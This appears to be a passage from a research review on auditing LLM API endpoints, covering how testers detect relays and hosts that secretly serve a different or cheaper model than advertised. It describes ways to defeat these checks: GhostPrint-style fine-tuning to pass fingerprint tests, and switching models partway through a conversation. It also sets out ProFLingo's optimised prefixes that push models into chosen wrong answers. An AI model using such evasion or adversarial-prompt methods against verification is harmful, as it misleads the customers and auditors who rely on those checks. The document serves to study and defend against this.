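They varied α in steps from 0.05 to 1 and had each version answer the same general prompts. The classifier distinguished the adapted model from the original more accurately as α increased. From wording alone, it was right 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen, averaged over all the steps. It could barely distinguish each version from the one a step below it, and was right 52% of the time for Llama and 57% for Qwen.

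Only α differed between the versions, so the experiment shows that similar weights cause similar replies. It also shows that a small change to the weights can affect replies on unrelated subjects, since the training examples were maths problems and most of the prompts were not about maths. Gao and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned Llama 3 on code.

This also happens in practice with fine-tuned models. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, LLMmap did worst on Llama 3 70B, mostly because it confused the model with close relatives such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a version that the company Abacus.AI had fine-tuned. LLMmap recognised Smaug itself 92% of the time.

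Some derivatives are easier to recognise. The same database held two models that other companies had built on the smaller Llama 3 8B, and LLMmap recognised them 93% and 98% of the time. This is probably because extra training changes some derivatives more than others. Enough extra training can even outweigh what a derivative inherits. The Nvidia model was built on Llama, but its random choices resemble Qwen's more than its parent's.

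### Post-training and refusals

Post-training includes instruction tuning and teaches a model what to refuse. If a vendor reuses the same examples and rules for several models, those models will probably respond in similar ways. For example, Pasquini and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models, when asked about their identity, declined to give information that might "compromise my internal architecture or development process", a reply they saw from no other models.

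A tester who asked only that question might recognise a Gemma model but not know which one it was. With all eight of its questions, however, LLMmap identified each of the six Gemma models at least 94% of the time. Pasquini and colleagues also report that refusals of harmful requests can differ between versions of a model, so refusals are useful for telling related models apart as well as for grouping them.

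So models in a family can share a way of refusing, but it is still conjecture that this causes many of the observed confusions. The comparisons described here don't separate post-training from the other things these models share. A direct test would apply the same post-training to two unrelated base models and check whether a classifier began to confuse them.

### Training on another model's outputs

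A model trained on another model's text can pick up that model's name, as SOLAR did. LLMmap still recognised SOLAR 99% of the time, so the name didn't make SOLAR hard to tell from OpenAI's own models.

In distillation, a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher. Modarres and colleagues compared three such students with their teachers. Given one reply, their classifier correctly told teacher from student 75% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and its 4B student, 78% for Gemma 2 27B and its 2B student, and 99.6% for Mistral NeMo 12B and its 8B student. These pairs were about as easy to tell apart as ordinary siblings, or easier. Part of the Mistral difference was in surface wording, since accuracy fell to 88% after another model paraphrased all the replies.

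Ordinary distillation therefore doesn't seem to make a student pass for its teacher, but training aimed at a fingerprint test can. Fang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a project that showed how a provider could fine-tune a cheaper model to pass such tests. A cheat could use this training to make models from different vendors resemble each other on these tests.

### Siblings that know different things

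KBF, the factual-recall test of Fang and colleagues, is strong evidence that family resemblance affects some kinds of reply more than others. If it affected them all equally, no method could separate siblings well, but KBF detected all 12 of the within-family substitutions that Fang and colleagues counted as economically relevant. Ten of these replaced a model with one from a cheaper price tier, such as GPT-5.4 with GPT-4.1 mini. The other two replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was in the same tier, and vice versa.

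The likely explanation is that models from the same family can write alike but store different facts. A smaller model can store fewer obscure facts, so it will get many of them wrong even if it was trained on the same data and phrases its answers the same way. KBF scores only the facts, not the phrasing.

Two features of the experiment may have made the task easier. In two of the 12 cases, the substitute was Qwen3.5-9B, which is also the usual model in KBF's contrast filter. Also, all 16 models came from their original makers, so the test included no third-party derivatives like Smaug. A lightly fine-tuned derivative would presumably keep most of its parent's factual knowledge and mistakes, so it might be much harder for KBF to detect.

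KBF's results also depend on which of the two models the seller claims to serve:

| Claimed model | Model actually served | Mismatched answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.5-27B | 46% | Different |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | 15% | Same |
| Any of the six flagships | GPT-4.1-nano | 72–79% | Different |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Any of the six flagships | 17–21% | Nearly always same |

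This happens because KBF draws its questions from the edge of the claimed model's knowledge. If the claimed model is large, those questions include many facts that its smaller sibling never learned. If the claimed model is the small one, the large model can answer most of the questions correctly, so its answers differ mainly where the small model was wrong. Gao and colleagues instead measure the distance between two sets of replies to the same prompts, which is the same whichever set comes first.

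The threshold adds to the asymmetry. For Qwen3.5-27B, KBF kept only 115 questions, and the model disagreed with its own stored answers on about five of them. This puts the upper confidence bound on its mismatch rate at about 11%. An endpoint has to mismatch on roughly 17% of the questions to fail, so the larger model from the same family passed with a mismatch rate of 15%.

Fang and colleagues tested 85 upgrades, in which an endpoint served a more expensive model than the one it claimed, and KBF missed 13 of them. The claimed model was GPT-4.1-nano in ten of the misses, Qwen3.5-9B in two and Qwen3.5-27B in one. Only two of the more expensive models came from OpenAI, so at least eight of the ten missed upgrades from GPT-4.1-nano involved a different vendor, and the misses provide little evidence about the effect of family resemblance.

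The swap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two models from the same family, was the closest to going undetected. KBF's usual test caught it, but the gap between the endpoint's mismatch rate and the reference's own rate was the smallest of the 155 substitutions in the main experiment, which included swaps between families. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which flags an endpoint if this gap exceeds a fixed margin. The rule caught all 155 substitutions with margins of up to 6 percentage points, but with a margin of 7 points it missed only the Sonnet–Opus swap. If a relay made the same swap on only half of its requests, the gap would shrink to about 3 points, and the usual test would probably miss it.

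### One pair of siblings under different decision rules

The same resemblance can produce opposite errors, depending on how the tester decides. Suppose a relay advertises Llama 3.1 70B, and the tester's database holds fingerprints of both the 70B and the 8B model. The tester collects a fingerprint from the relay and measures its distance to each. These distances are invented for illustration:

| Model the relay serves | Distance to 70B | Distance to 8B | Verdict if the nearest entry must be 70B | Verdict if the distance to 70B must be at most 0.20 |
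|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 0.12 | 0.10 | Different (false alarm) | Same (correct) |
| 8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | Different (correct) | Same (missed substitution) |

The nearest-entry rule flags the honest relay because the sibling's entry happens to lie slightly closer. If the tester were identifying an unknown model instead of checking a claim, the same distances would give the wrong name. In the test by Fang and colleagues, LLMmap's five false alarms came from applying this rule to a database of its original library plus 16 new entries.

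Deleting the 8B entry would stop this false alarm, but the rule would then miss the real swap, because 70B would be the nearest remaining entry for both relays and both would pass. Merging the two siblings into a single "Llama 3.1" entry has the same effect. That may suit a tester who only needs to know the family, but it is useless to a customer who suspects that a relay has replaced the large model with the small one to save money.

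The threshold rule doesn't use the 8B entry. It passes both the honest relay and the swapped one, because the sibling lies well within the accepted distance. A stricter limit of 0.125 would give the right verdict in both cases. But the two relays' distances to 70B differ by only 0.01, so the stricter limit would work in practice only if an honest relay's distance hardly changed from one collection to the next.

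An equality test compares the relay only with a trusted copy of the 70B model, so a similar 8B model can't raise its false-alarm rate. The similarity only makes the test miss substitutions. For example, Gao and colleagues' test missed a quarter of the swaps between these two models. Testing more replies would catch more of these swaps.

### When resemblance is the evidence

A model's owner who suspects that a company has secretly built a product on it wants instead to know whether the product descends from the original, even if it has a new name, further training and a different style. Ancestry tests use the resemblance between related models as evidence, and the dangerous error is a false match with a model that someone else trained independently.

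Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProFLingo*, look for inherited weaknesses. They wrote 50 simple questions and chose a wrong answer for each. For "Where does the sun rise?", for example, the wrong answer is that it rises in the north. They then searched for a nonsense prefix that makes the original model give the wrong answer. If q is the question and t the wrong answer, the search looks for the prefix r that minimises:

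L(r) = −Σ log P(t | h[r + "simply answer:" + q]), summed over the templates h

The owner doesn't know which template the suspect service wraps around a user's message, so Jin and colleagues optimised each 32-token prefix for two templates at once. The search uses the original model's weights to find replacement tokens that make the wrong answer more likely. The search took about an hour and a half per question on one graphics processor.

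ProFLingo's prefixes must not mislead models in general. If a prefix stated that the sun rises in the north, an unrelated model might repeat the claim. Jin and colleagues therefore excluded the key word of the wrong answer and built the prefixes only from fragments of words. TRAP's suffixes have similar restrictions, but ProFLingo's prompts are chosen to keep working on a model's descendants.

The test score is the share of the 50 prompts that draw the chosen wrong answer from the suspect:

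| Models tested | Original: Llama 2 7B | Original: Mistral 7B v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fine-tuned derivatives | 12–58% | 14–32% |
| One sibling from the same maker | 10% (Llama 2 13B) | 70% (Mistral 7B v0.2) |
| Eight unrelated models | 0–4% | 0–2% |

Every derivative scored higher than every unrelated model, but the sibling results are harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues class Mistral 7B v0.2 as a separately trained model, yet it scored more than twice as high as any known derivative of v0.1. They suggest that similar data, design and training gave the two models similar weaknesses. Alternatively, v0.2 may have inherited weights from v0.1. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on just 40 examples, it scored 72%, so v0.2's score of 70% is about what a lightly modified copy might produce.

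They argue that such siblings don't undermine the method, because only the original's owner could train a model that similar. That is reasonable for proving ownership, since Mistral owns both versions. It is less helpful to an owner who needs to prove which version a company copied, perhaps because the two have different licences.

The dividing line between derivatives and unrelated models is also uncertain. Jin and colleagues used a threshold of 10%, or five of the 50 prompts, which they call arbitrary. Llama 2 13B scored exactly five. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on a further 500 billion tokens, gave six of the wrong answers, and the highest-scoring unrelated models gave two. If two models had the same underlying rate, and the prompts were independent, one would lead by at least four answers about 13% of the time. None of the 16 comparisons with unrelated models reached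 the threshold, but so few comparisons can't rule out a false-match rate of several per cent.

Fine-tuning weakens the inherited signal quickly at first and then more slowly. In the experiment with Llama 2 7B, the lowest score was 24%, in a run of 240,000 examples with settings meant to change the model as much as possible. Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which had much heavier post-training, scored 14%. A company with enough computing power could probably fine-tune a derivative until it scored below the threshold, but Jin and colleagues point out that such a company could also afford to train its own model.

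Whether a high score is a false match can depend on what counts as ancestry. MiniMA-3B, distilled from Llama 2 7B, scored 24%. This is a correct match if the owner's complaint is that someone trained on its model's outputs, but it could lead to a false accusation if the complaint is that someone copied the weights. An owner who can obtain the suspect model's weights can get better evidence. Meng and colleagues mention REEF, which gives two models the same inputs and compares the activity in their internal layers.

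## Why are honest endpoints flagged?

A test flags an honest endpoint when something other than the model changes the replies by more than the test allows for. The tester collects reference replies under one set of conditions, but the endpoint may add instructions, use a different temperature, run on different hardware, or answer in the middle of a long conversation. These differences mostly cause false alarms, unlike resemblance between models of the same family, which mostly makes tests miss substitutions.

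### System prompts, temperature and retrieved text

A system prompt can change the wording of every reply, but it usually affects factual answers less. Fang and colleagues put KBF's questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 through three coding agents, which add their own long instructions to every request. One of them, OpenClaw, adds about 30 kilobytes. All four combinations of model and agent they tried passed, although the instructions seem to have had some effect. Through OpenClaw, about 5% of the answers differed from the stored ones, compared with 0.45% in a Claude Code session with instructions to answer from memory.

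A relay may also ignore the temperature a customer requests and use its own. Gao and colleagues' equality test flags large temperature changes almost every time. Zhang and colleagues exclude temperature changes from the scope of IRIS, because a relay that charges by the token earns nothing extra from them. KBF tolerates moderate changes, but at temperature 1 GPT-4.1-nano did not reproduce 18.5% of its own stored answers and so failed the test. The model had only 109 test questions, and its answers to 7% of them were already inconsistent at temperature 0.

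Services that search a collection of documents and paste the results into the prompt are harder to judge. If the reference model always gives the wrong boiling point for a compound and the service retrieves a page with the right one, the same model will probably copy the page. A factual test will then count a mismatch because the endpoint has become more accurate. KBF passed every honest endpoint with retrieved text in the comparison below, presumably because the passages were unrelated to its questions.

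### Six methods on the same endpoints

Fang and colleagues compared KBF with five other methods on endpoints they had chosen themselves. Earlier sections described four of these. The fifth, GateScope, classifies models by their answers to 55 competition and factual questions.

The first tests used honest endpoints with no added wrapper. The next tests used five models, each in six configurations. One configuration used temperature 0 and no role prompt. The other five gave the model a role, such as customer support or medical triage, at temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and two of these also added retrieved text. This made 30 trials on honest endpoints and 60 on swapped ones.

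| Method | Honest endpoints flagged, no wrapper | Flagged at temperature 0, no role prompt | Flagged across all six configurations | Substitutions caught across all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| GateScope | 0 of 12 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Model Equality Testing | 1 of 16 | 4 of 5 | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint | 1 of 16 | 4 of 5 | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |
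| IRIS | 4 of 16 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 3 of 5 | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |

Model Equality Testing detected every substitution, but it returned "different" in 89 of 90 trials, so its verdict provided almost no information. ZeroPrint flagged 77% of the honest endpoints and 75% of the swapped ones, which is no better than guessing.

Temperature alone seems to account for many of these false alarms. At temperature 0 without a role prompt, Model Equality Testing and ZeroPrint each flagged four of the five honest endpoints, so adding a role prompt could cause at most one more false alarm per test. Model Equality Testing needs reference replies sampled at a temperature above zero, so an endpoint at zero was bound to look different.

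Most of LLMmap's false alarms occur because it chooses the wrong entry from its database even without a wrapper. Its usual test, with temperature 0 and no system prompt, flagged three of the five models. LLMmap flagged three or four in each of the other configurations, so the wrappers added only one false alarm to the 18 we would expect at three per configuration. It may have mistaken the honest endpoints for sibling models, but Fang and colleagues don't list the wrong entries, so we can't check.

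The comparison favours KBF. Fang and colleagues designed KBF for this task but had to adapt LLMmap and ZeroPrint, which have other purposes. KBF also screens its questions at temperatures 0 and 0.7, and every configuration in the comparison used a temperature within that range.

The scoring also depends on KBF's operational standard of sameness, under which an endpoint with a new role prompt is still honest. Model Equality Testing uses the strict standard, under which a medical role prompt makes the null hypothesis false. By that standard, most of its 29 rejections were probably correct. They are false alarms only for a customer who wants to know whether the model is the right one and doesn't mind the role prompt. A tester who knew the role prompt could have removed the difference by adding the same prompt to the reference.

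The samples are also small. Seeing no false alarms in 30 independent trials would rule out only false-alarm rates above about 10%, and these 30 aren't fully independent because they reuse five models. The large gaps between methods are still convincing. KBF's lead over Model Equality Testing is too large to be luck, but it might shrink if the tester could match the configurations.

### How rounding errors reach the text

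Two endpoints can run the same weights on the same prompt and still compute slightly different probabilities. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

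In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) show the same effect on real graphics processors. They added up 10,000 products that should total exactly 1. An Nvidia A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. A language model performs billions of such operations for each token, and the errors accumulate.

The errors usually don't change the output, because the most likely token is much more probable than the second most likely. They can change it when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38% on one combination of software and hardware, 50% on another and 56% on a third. At temperature 0, the model answers "No" on the first combination and "Yes" on the third.

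They then tried to identify the system behind a model from its text alone. They ran three small models on 30 combinations of inference engine (the program that runs the model and schedules requests), attention software (the code for one of the main calculations) and graphics processor. Their prompts included thousands of yes-or-no questions, requests to recall a rare string, and requests to repeat a sentence 100 times. A classifier learned which replies came from which system:

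| Component | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy at temperature 0 | At temperature 0.3 | At temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% |
| Attention software | 17% | 100% | 71% | 46% |
| Graphics processor | 33% | 100% | 78% | 58% |

The results at temperatures above 0 combine 50 replies to each prompt. At temperature 0, as few as 113 prompts identified all three components. These prompts were chosen to expose rounding, so ordinary questions would reveal much less. But the experiment shows that the differences are consistent, so a strict test with enough replies can flag a relay for using a different graphics processor.

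Even a single machine can compute different results from the same input. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines in which a Qwen3 model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, can also vary because each group of weights can handle only a limited number of tokens at once. Other customers' requests can therefore influence which groups process yours.

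Karvonen and colleagues suggest allowing for this by collecting replies from several deployments that everyone accepts as honest and flagging an endpoint only when it deviates more than those deployments do. They say that users must still decide for themselves which differences are acceptable. When they ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with the Hugging Face software instead of vLLM, a widely used inference engine, the deviations were about as large as those from storing part of the model's working memory in 8 bits, so they left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest group.

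### The same model from different providers

Providers differ in precision, software and hardware, so comparing several that sell the same model shows the combined effect of these differences. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Nemo on OpenRouter, which lets customers choose the provider. They asked each provider for random strings of digits and bits, repeating each question 80 times, and trained a classifier to tell apart the replies of each pair of providers. It succeeded for 14 of the 15 pairs.

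The exception was a pair of Llama providers that both advertised 16-bit weights, in slightly different formats. Advertised precision doesn't explain all the other results, since the classifier perfectly separated two providers that both advertised Mistral Nemo in 8 bits. Mistral's own endpoint also differed from those of all three resellers of its model, so a strict test that used Mistral's endpoint as the reference would have flagged all three.

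Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software. That is plausible for most of the pairs, but nobody inspected the providers' weights. One reseller's Mistral Nemo was perfectly separable from each of the other three versions, including Mistral's own. Unusual software or a different model could cause this. The experiment shows that endpoints with the same advertised name differ, but not whether all of them were honest.

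Bruckner found a similar spread in one-word answers. Two or more providers had supplied enough answers to compare for 31 models, which gave 34 pairs. The median distance between two providers of the same model was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

Ten of the 34 pairs exceeded the cut-off, meaning they were farther apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner overstates this result by writing that the pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do, and Fang and colleagues repeat the error, describing them as farther apart than different models. Some pairs did go well beyond the cut-off. Two providers of Llama 3.2 3B were 0.716 apart, more than most unrelated models. GPT-4 from OpenAI and GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure service were 0.392 apart, a little less than the median for different models. A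 secret substitution seems unlikely there, because OpenAI's weights aren't public and Microsoft is a licensed host. Different snapshots of GPT-4 or different serving software are more natural explanations.

Random choices are especially sensitive to such differences because the tester measures the probabilities. If rounding or quantization moves the probability of "47" from 40% to 35%, the tester can detect the change with enough answers. A factual answer at temperature 0 changes only if the top token changes, and KBF also allows small numerical errors. Fang and colleagues tested both kinds of question on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from five providers. KBF passed all five, with mismatch rates between 5.75% and 6.44%. IRIS flagged the copy on Amazon Bedrock, where 10 of 64 replies counted as atypical, when about three would be normal.

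KBF's usual rule allows small differences in factual answers between a provider and the reference. It had passed nine providers that served quantized models, so Fang and colleagues re-examined them with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the provider and the reference had different results. If the two are equivalent, each should do worse on about half of those questions. Four of the nine providers differed from the reference at the 5% level, and two would remain after a correction for making nine comparisons.

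### Long conversations

A tester normally sends each question in a new conversation. Real users often continue old ones, and the client software then resends the whole exchange with every request. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that this history can make a model fail a comparison with itself.

Tian had models hold eight-turn conversations that began with real users' requests. After four turns, Tian copied each conversation and continued the copy with test questions, which the same model answered. The reference answers came from new conversations, and Tian set the thresholds so that about 5% of honest new conversations would fail.

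Five of nine honest models failed on random-number questions in more than 15% of long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed in 28% of them and Gemma-3-27B in all of them. Gemma's most common answer changed from "3", which it gave 94% of the time in new conversations, to "7", which it gave 77% of the time in long ones. LLMmap's questions produced false alarms in 35% to 100% of long conversations, depending on the model, partly because the answers began to refer to what the user had said earlier.

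The equality test of Gao and colleagues did worst. It rejected each of the nine honest models in 55% to 100% of repeated tests, compared with only 1% to 11% when both sets of replies came from new conversations. The strict null hypothesis is false in the first comparison too, since the two sets of replies follow different inputs. But a customer who tests a relay partway through an ordinary conversation would learn nothing about the model from such a rejection.

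A simplified version of KBF was steadier. Its decision rule flagged 3% of honest long conversations and caught 97% of substitutes. With a threshold taken directly from new conversations, it would have flagged 25% of Gemma's long conversations and 11% of Qwen's. KBF's rule flagged fewer because it uses a cautious upper bound on the honest mismatch rate, which happened to leave enough room for the effect of the conversation history. Tian could use this method for only two of the three models tried, because the third, OLMo, produced just six stable facts.

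Conversation history also helps a dishonest relay avoid detection. The relay can send the first four turns to the claimed model and the rest to a cheaper one, which reads the earlier replies and imitates their style. In Tian's data, turns 5 to 8 carried 79% of the input tokens, and switching after turn 4 saved between 52% and 61% of the bill. A text classifier caught 87% of Claude Haiku 5.5's replies when Haiku had written the whole conversation, but 54% when it replaced Claude Sonnet 5.5 after turn 4. When DeepSeek replaced Sonnet, the rate fell from 97% to 72%.

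These falls are missed substitutions, a separate problem from the false alarms above. They occurred with a classifier applied to ordinary replies, while random-number questions still caught nearly every substitute after the switch. Tian traced the imitation to style by rewriting the earlier turns. The effect shrank when another model restated those turns in its own words. When Tian rewrote them in the style of a third model, the substitute's replies moved towards that model.

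### Giving the reference the same conversation

Tian proposes a test called Lineup that removes the mismatch by giving the reference the same history. After the relay replies to a turn, the auditor sends the whole conversation up to that point to the official model m times. A classifier scores the relay's reply and the m official replies by how much each resembles the claimed model's writing. The auditor then finds the rank of the relay's reply:

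u = [official replies with a lower score + V × (official replies with an equal score + 1)] / (m + 1)

V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the relay uses the claimed model under the same settings, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test. A substitute tends to rank low. Unlike the earlier test, Lineup needs only the official API.

One turn gives little evidence. With four official replies, an honest relay's reply comes last one time in five. The auditor therefore combines k turns:

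F = −2 × Σ ln(u)

Over four turns, an honest relay's F exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time. If u is 0.1 at every turn, F is 18.4 and the relay fails, but if one of the four values is 0.5 instead, F is 15.2 and the relay just passes.

Tian tested this on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with four official replies per turn. Lineup flagged 5.6% of 160 honest conversations, close to the intended 5%. It caught 81% of the conversations in which a substitute model took over. The rate ranged from 57% to 97% across six pairs of models, and was 78% when Haiku replaced Sonnet. An audit of four turns takes 16 calls to the official model and costs about $0.45 for Sonnet.

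The shared history matters more than the ranking. Tian also tried the maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic that had rejected all nine honest models, with references that shared the conversation's history. With a suitable measure of similarity between replies, this test flagged 5% of the honest conversations and caught every substitute. The original false alarms therefore came from using references without the history, not from the statistic.

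Lineup can still flag honest relays that use different settings, depending on how the auditor scores the replies. Tian tested it on open models with a changed temperature, an added system prompt or 8-bit weights. Using the classifier's score, Lineup flagged these endpoints in 0% to 14% of trials, close to the rate for unchanged endpoints. Using a score based on the exact probability of each reply, it flagged endpoints with a changed temperature every time. The classifier's score is therefore the better choice for an auditor who only wants to know which model is answering.

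The official replies should also be collected at the same time as the relay's, because a provider can change its model at any moment. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days after the relay's, and Lineup flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. Tian blames the delay, but this is weak evidence. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest conversations on average would flag at least 3 of 24 about 12% of the time, and the earlier run also used a different reasoning setting.

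### Models that change after enrolment

A stored fingerprint describes a model on the day the tester collected it. If the maker updates the model, an honest relay that passes on the new version may fail the old test. Fang and colleagues measured this by repeatedly testing 16 official endpoints against their own earlier answers, starting on 15 March 2026.

All 16 models still passed after seven weeks. After nine weeks, Qwen3.5-397B failed, with its mismatch rate up from 1.7% to 7.8%, and Llama 4 Scout failed narrowly. With 16 tests at the 5% level, a narrow failure or two could be chance. Fang and colleagues reproduced the Qwen result on the maker's own API, so that change was probably real.

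On 10 September, almost six months after the start, Fang and colleagues retested 11 of the endpoints once. Ten passed, but GLM-5 failed. Its mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, a result that chance would produce less than once in a billion tests. When they enrolled it again that month with new questions, it contradicted its own answers only 6.6% of the time. Its answers were fairly consistent, but some of them had changed since March.

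These tests can't show what changed. The maker may have updated the weights, the provider may have changed its software or precision, or the service may have a fault. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's own service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes stopped the most likely token from being chosen. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in reply. A relay that honestly forwarded requests to Anthropic during those weeks could have failed a comparison with earlier replies.

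How often testers need to renew other kinds of fingerprint is less clear. Bruckner measured stability only over a short period and left drift over several months to future work. With any method, the auditor can check for drift by retesting the official endpoint on the same day as the relay. If both fail against the stored answers, the model has probably changed since enrolment, and the auditor needs a new fingerprint before judging the relay. If only the relay fails, drift at the official endpoint can't be the reason, but the relay may be running an older version of the right model.

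## What have audits of commercial services found, and what does a flag prove?

Four audits of commercial services have flagged between 29% and 100% of the third-party endpoints they tested. These shares aren't estimates of a single fraud rate, because the audits covered different markets and used different standards for what counts as the same model.

| Audit | Endpoints | Method | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
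| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 Llama endpoints from nine hosts | Model Equality Testing against Meta's weights | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, September to December 2025 | 24 endpoints on three relays | LLMmap, nearest of 60 entries | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | 42 endpoints on eleven relays | KBF | 12 (29%) |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | Six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model | One-token replies against official probabilities | 6 (100%) |

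### Companies that host open models

The first and last audits tested companies that run published weights on their own machines. Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving four Llama models, for less than $1 per endpoint, and flagged 11. Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, 31 honest endpoints would produce fewer than two flags on average, so chance can't explain 11. But a quantized copy, a watermark or a wrongly implemented sampling setting could explain a flag. Some endpoints' outputs were farther from those of Meta's weights than an entirely different model's would have been. Even that doesn't prove a swap, because the outputs of a badly configured copy of the right model could be just as far away. The results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about the same companies today.

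Wu and colleagues sent each of 12 prompts 50 times to seven services hosting DeepSeek, and compared the one-token replies with the probabilities that DeepSeek's own API reports. Their score is close to 0 when the two agree. DeepSeek's own service scored −0.0007 and passed. The other six, including services from Alibaba, Baidu and DigitalOcean, scored between 0.12 and 0.57 and failed. Each of the six had a corrected p-value of 0.00035, the lowest possible with 20,000 simulated samples and seven services. This means that none of the simulated samples deviated as much as any of the six hosts did.

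It seems more likely that the test detects ordinary differences between hosts than that all six hosts changed the model. The control couldn't rule out ordinary differences, because it compared DeepSeek's service with itself. Running a trusted copy of the weights on other machines would have been a better control, showing how far an honest host can deviate. Wu and colleagues say that a rejection doesn't identify a changed checkpoint, precision or serving policy. They also found little association between a host's score and its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

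### Relays that resell access

For *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang and colleagues chose three (A, E and H) of the 17 relays they had found and tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each. LLMmap returned the wrong model for 11 of the 24 endpoints. For three more, it returned the right name, but the distance was over 1.25 times the official endpoint's.

Seven of the 11 wrong names belonged to another model from the same vendor, and four of those seven were more expensive than the model the customer had ordered. For example, relay H charged $0.27 per million input tokens for GPT-5 mini, and LLMmap matched its replies to GPT-5, for which OpenAI charged $1.25. Unless the relay had a very cheap source of GPT-5, it would lose money by serving it at that price, so LLMmap probably confused the two OpenAI models. Relay A's case is less clear because it charged about seven times Google's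 price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and could have made a profit serving the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, which LLMmap matched to its replies.

In two other cases, LLMmap matched DeepSeek's reasoning model to DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. A relay could produce this result by switching reasoning off. Accuracy results support that explanation for relay A, which scored 39 percentage points below the official endpoint on AIME, a mathematics competition.

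Passing the test didn't guarantee good service either. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three relays, yet accuracy on a medical exam fell from 84% at the official endpoint to about 37% on the relays. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays served the right model with its reasoning cut back. All three relays agreed with the official endpoint on almost exactly the same share of questions (49.6%), so they may have shared a supplier or a fault. LLMmap also recognised Gemini 2.5 Pro on Relay A, and Model Equality Testing found no significant difference on AIME, but the relay scored 40 points below the official endpoint on that benchmark.

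Fang and colleagues audited eleven other relays with KBF. The flags were concentrated on the most expensive models:

| Advertised model | Relays flagged |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 11 |
| GLM-4.7 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | None |

The 12 flags vary a lot in strength. On one relay, Opus's answers differed from the stored ones on 47.9% of the questions, and Sonnet's on 43.8%. These rates are more than twice the 20% that a genuine Kimi K2 reached when Fang and colleagues told it to give approximate answers, so a different model is a likely explanation. Another relay had rates of 19.7% and 13.4%, which could come from a partial swap but are within the range that genuine endpoints have reached after an update or under an unusual prompt. Two more Opus flags, at 8.2% and 9.0%, were close to the cut-off. Fang and colleagues had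 enrolled Opus through Amazon, and their check that KBF tolerates different official routes covered only Sonnet, so the route may have contributed to these two flags.

Price differences are some of the best evidence that the Claude flags are more than noise. Seven relays sold the same Claude models at two prices. KBF flagged the cheaper version of Opus on five of the seven relays and the more expensive version on one. For Sonnet, it flagged two cheaper versions and one more expensive one. Average mismatch rates were about 16% for the cheaper versions and 5% to 8% for the more expensive ones. Instructions that a relay adds to every request can't explain this gap, because both versions came from the same relay. But the sample is small, and if price made no difference, a split at least as uneven as the one for Opus would still occur by chance about 5% of the time.

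A cheap version may still be the right model. Relay E, in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, bought from more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of their endpoints "reverse-engineered" or "web-based". A supplier that resells access to a chat website might deliver the model with the website's own instructions and limits. KBF accepted Claude as genuine even when it ran with the long instructions of coding agents, so instructions alone probably wouldn't produce the largest mismatches.

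### Two estimates of the same methods' error rates

Zhang and colleagues checked their methods on six endpoints they had set up themselves. Three honestly served GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The other three were labelled with the same names but served GLM-4-9B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. LLMmap raised false alarms in 3% of decisions on the honest endpoints and missed 5% of the swaps. Model Equality Testing raised false alarms in 4.67% and missed 18.67%. Fang and colleagues found far higher false-alarm rates in their comparison. LLMmap flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints without a wrapper, and Model Equality Testing flagged 29 of 30 across varied configurations.

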